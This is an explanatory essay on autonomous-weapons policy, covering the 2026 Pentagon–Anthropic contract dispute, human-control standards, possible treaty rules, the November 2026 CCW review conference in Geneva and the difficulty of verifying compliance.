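In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over whether a supplier may limit how armed forces use its product. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

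Anthropic objected to the weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments, had earlier overseen the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. He told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Anthropic accepted that autonomous weapons can make sense but believed that large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and include Claude, are not ready to run them. Horowitz agreed, and he doubted that a weapon built on such a model would pass the Pentagon's own review. As far as he knew, the Pentagon was not asking for one, so this part of the dispute concerned a possible future request.

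The government explains its reasoning in the June memorandum, which does not name Anthropic. According to the memorandum, troops depend on AI systems for their missions, so no company should be able to disable one, prevent its use or substantially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The government holds that authority over military missions passes from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders, so suppliers should have no veto.

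Both positions are reasonable up to a point. A manufacturer that believes its product will fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that task. But an army cannot plan a campaign around software that its supplier might withdraw halfway through. Clear limits in the original contract would reduce that problem, because the army would know beforehand what it had to buy elsewhere.

"Any lawful use" is also a looser limit than it may sound, because the directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. Horowitz answered that other rules, tied to the law of war, make people responsible for every use of force. When Schneider asked what would happen if leaders ignored those rules, Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all. His reply leaves out the more ordinary possibility that officials sincerely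 consider a weapon lawful and overestimate how well it works.

Some people proposed that companies let the military run their models only in data centres, not on the weapons themselves. Horowitz had some sympathy for this, because autonomous weapons generally operate without a data link. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for drones that had a working link, without anyone approving the attacks. CSIS argues that autonomy is moving into this kind of targeting software, so a rule about where a model runs could miss much of what worries people.

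### Human judgement and human control

Many supporters of a treaty want it to require "meaningful human control", which means people must understand and influence each use of force well enough to be in charge of it. Forty-two states called for this standard in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia was not among them, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight" in one document and to meaningful human control in another, while NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The American delegation opposed the term "human control" at the Geneva talks in March 2026 and reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care".

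These phrases can lead to different results. Suppose an officer studies an area carefully, finds no civilians, and releases a drone to hunt for targets there for six hours. The officer has exercised judgement in good faith, but whether the officer has control depends on whether anyone can foresee what the drone will encounter in the fifth hour or call it back.

According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that their standard of "appropriate" human judgement was vague on purpose, because the right amount varies with the circumstances. This makes sense for a ship's gun, which would be useless if it needed approval for every shot. But a government in a hurry could describe almost any arrangement as appropriate. "Meaningful human control" has the same weakness, so a treaty would also need limits that people can check against the facts of an attack.

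### What a treaty might prohibit and regulate

The main proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any whose effects their users cannot adequately predict and control. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to limits on what they may attack, where, for how long and under what supervision. The Red Cross has argued for such a combination, and Human Rights Watch has called for a treaty containing both bans and regulations.

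Limits on time and place help even if the software does not improve. Suppose that one civilian vehicle uses a road every 20 minutes, and a drone mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones. In ten minutes of searching, the drone would wrongly attack an average of:

0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 vehicles

Over six hours it would meet 18 civilian vehicles instead of half a vehicle on average, and the expected number of wrongful attacks would rise to:

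18 × 0.01 = 0.18 vehicles

The longer search is 36 times as dangerous to civilians on that road, although the drone is no worse at recognising them. The Harpy can search for nine hours. It attacks radars, so it might satisfy the limit on targets, but it could still break the limits on time and place.

### Missile defence under such a treaty

Missile defence would fit these rules fairly easily. A Patriot battery in automatic mode attacks mostly missiles, which are military objects by nature. It protects a known area, and its crew can switch automatic mode off. The treaty's wording would still matter. A ban on weapons *capable* of killing people could cover a Phalanx, because the gun can shoot down a crewed aircraft, but a ban on weapons designed or used to target people probably would not.

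Supervision is harder to regulate, because requiring the crew to supervise each engagement adds little when they have only seconds to react. A better rule might require a person to decide when automatic mode is justified, keep friendly and civilian flights away, and switch the mode off afterwards.

A treaty could also limit automatic fire by speed. Suppose it allowed a battery to fire without approval only at objects faster than 800 metres a second, which is beyond almost all crewed aircraft. This would protect airliners and returning jets as long as the radar measured their speed correctly. A sea-skimming missile at 900 metres a second would still trigger automatic fire. A slower cruise missile at 250 metres a second would need a person's approval, and if the radar first saw it 15 kilometres away, the crew would have:

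15,000 ÷ 250 = 60 seconds

That might be enough for one missile, but perhaps not for 20 arriving together. Governments would then want an exception for mass attacks, and the crew might use it just when the radar screen was most confusing.

### An attacking missile that changes course

The treaty would mostly not cover a missile that dodges on its way to an airbase, because people selected its target. The ban on uncontrollable weapons would apply only if the treaty also covered autonomous steering. Negotiators might reasonably leave steering out, since a broader treaty could affect ordinary guided missiles and lose the support of states that own them.

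Existing law would still apply to the missile. The American directive also requires semi-autonomous weapons to stay within the time and area that commanders intend, although it exempts them from senior review. A missile that had lost too much speed to reach its target would have to end the attack or get further instructions.

A missile without a data link cannot receive new instructions in flight. Designers could give it a safe place to come down or a way to destroy itself, but neither would help much if it was already over a town. Before each turn, the missile would need to calculate whether it could still reach either the target or a safe area after it. This would make it somewhat easier to intercept, because it could not make some of its most evasive turns.

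If the missile instead looked for another target, the treaty's limits on targets, place and time could apply to that search, even if the missile's designers thought of it only as a backup.

### The November conference in Geneva

Russia held up proceedings in a dispute over observers' rights when the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

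Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, reports that they aimed to negotiate it within one year. A proposal to finish by 2028 had wider support.

Jurist reports that halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about 77 per cent of its parties. But the count does not separate firm supporters from states that were only open to negotiating, and the coalition itself wants the treaty.

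*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in a newsletter that favours a treaty, describes in detail how the proposal shrank over the week.

| Time | What the draft asked states to do | Legal status of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Binding |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or alternatively "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
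| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Unclear, even to many delegates |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, including "prohibitions and restrictions" | Undecided |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions | Undecided |

The last two changes came after Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By then the supporters of a treaty had given up a commitment to binding rules. The conference ended just before five in the morning on 21 November.

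Under the final decision, the group of governmental experts will draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. A state that dislikes the draft can therefore block it in the expert group, or allow it to pass and later refuse to make it binding.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty. Russia argued that the law of war already covers these weapons, and cited its earlier paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. Its delegation reportedly also said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

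Russia's legal argument is partly right, because nobody disputes that existing law applies. But agreeing that it applies does not settle how long a commander may let a drone search or whether it may attack people. A treaty could set rules on such questions without replacing the general law, as earlier treaties did for particular weapons. The United States prefers voluntary norms, which governments can adopt quickly and revise as technology changes, but can also abandon just as quickly.

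Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. They noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate mandate for a treaty. Thöni also expected the coming work to identify which weapons the law of war should prohibit and which it could regulate, according to *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

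The Swiss defence has some basis. From 2024 to 2026 the expert group's task was only to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now it must produce the instrument itself. This is progress, but much less than most governments had wanted from the week.

The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots objected that the decision would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that armies were already using such technology. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch was disappointed that the conference had not acted as urgently as the pace of development required.

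Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look outside the CCW. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent, since its supporters negotiated it elsewhere after the CCW had agreed only on restrictions. Russia and the United States never joined the mine treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind willing states and make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not directly restrain these two governments, which did most to weaken the Geneva text.

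### Why compliance is hard to verify

Arms-control inspectors can count missiles and measure launchers, but they would have much more trouble telling apart two identical drones when only one waits for an operator's approval. Just Security points out that military policy alone can determine whether a drone waits, so inspectors would have to know which software each drone carried and what settings its users would choose in combat.

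Suppose that a state has a large stock of drones and has illegally enabled autonomous attacks on people in 5 per cent of them. If inspectors examined 59 drones at random, the chance of finding at least one illegal drone would be:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

The calculation is reassuring only if the illegal settings are still there when the inspectors arrive. A state with a few hours' notice might change the software on every drone and change it back after the inspection. The American approval process requires quick reprogramming because it allows engineers to correct dangerous behaviour.

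Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. At a later visit, they could compare it with the fingerprint of the software on a drone. They would need direct access to the drone's computer, because altered software could report a false fingerprint. A match would prove only that the program was the same, and a neural network's weights do not plainly show whom the drone would attack. Governments would also be reluctant to let foreigners study software that could reveal how to deceive their weapons.

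The software that chooses targets may run at a command post rather than on the drone. An inspector could then examine every drone and find only programs that steer it to coordinates sent from the command post. To verify compliance, inspectors would also have to examine the military's command networks, which are among its most closely guarded secrets.

If a recovered drone has a search camera but no means of receiving commands, no operator could have approved its attack after launch, although someone may have chosen the target beforehand. In most cases, though, wreckage doesn't show whether an operator approved an attack. A treaty could therefore require states to keep logs of commands and sensor data and hand them to investigators after a suspicious strike, although the state under suspicion would hold the logs until then.

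A treaty could still be useful despite these difficulties. The CCW banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without creating an inspection system. A ban on drones that target people could influence what companies sell, what military lawyers approve and what soldiers are willing to do. But a state that gave up such drones would have to accept that a rival might secretly keep the software, ready to install when a war began.
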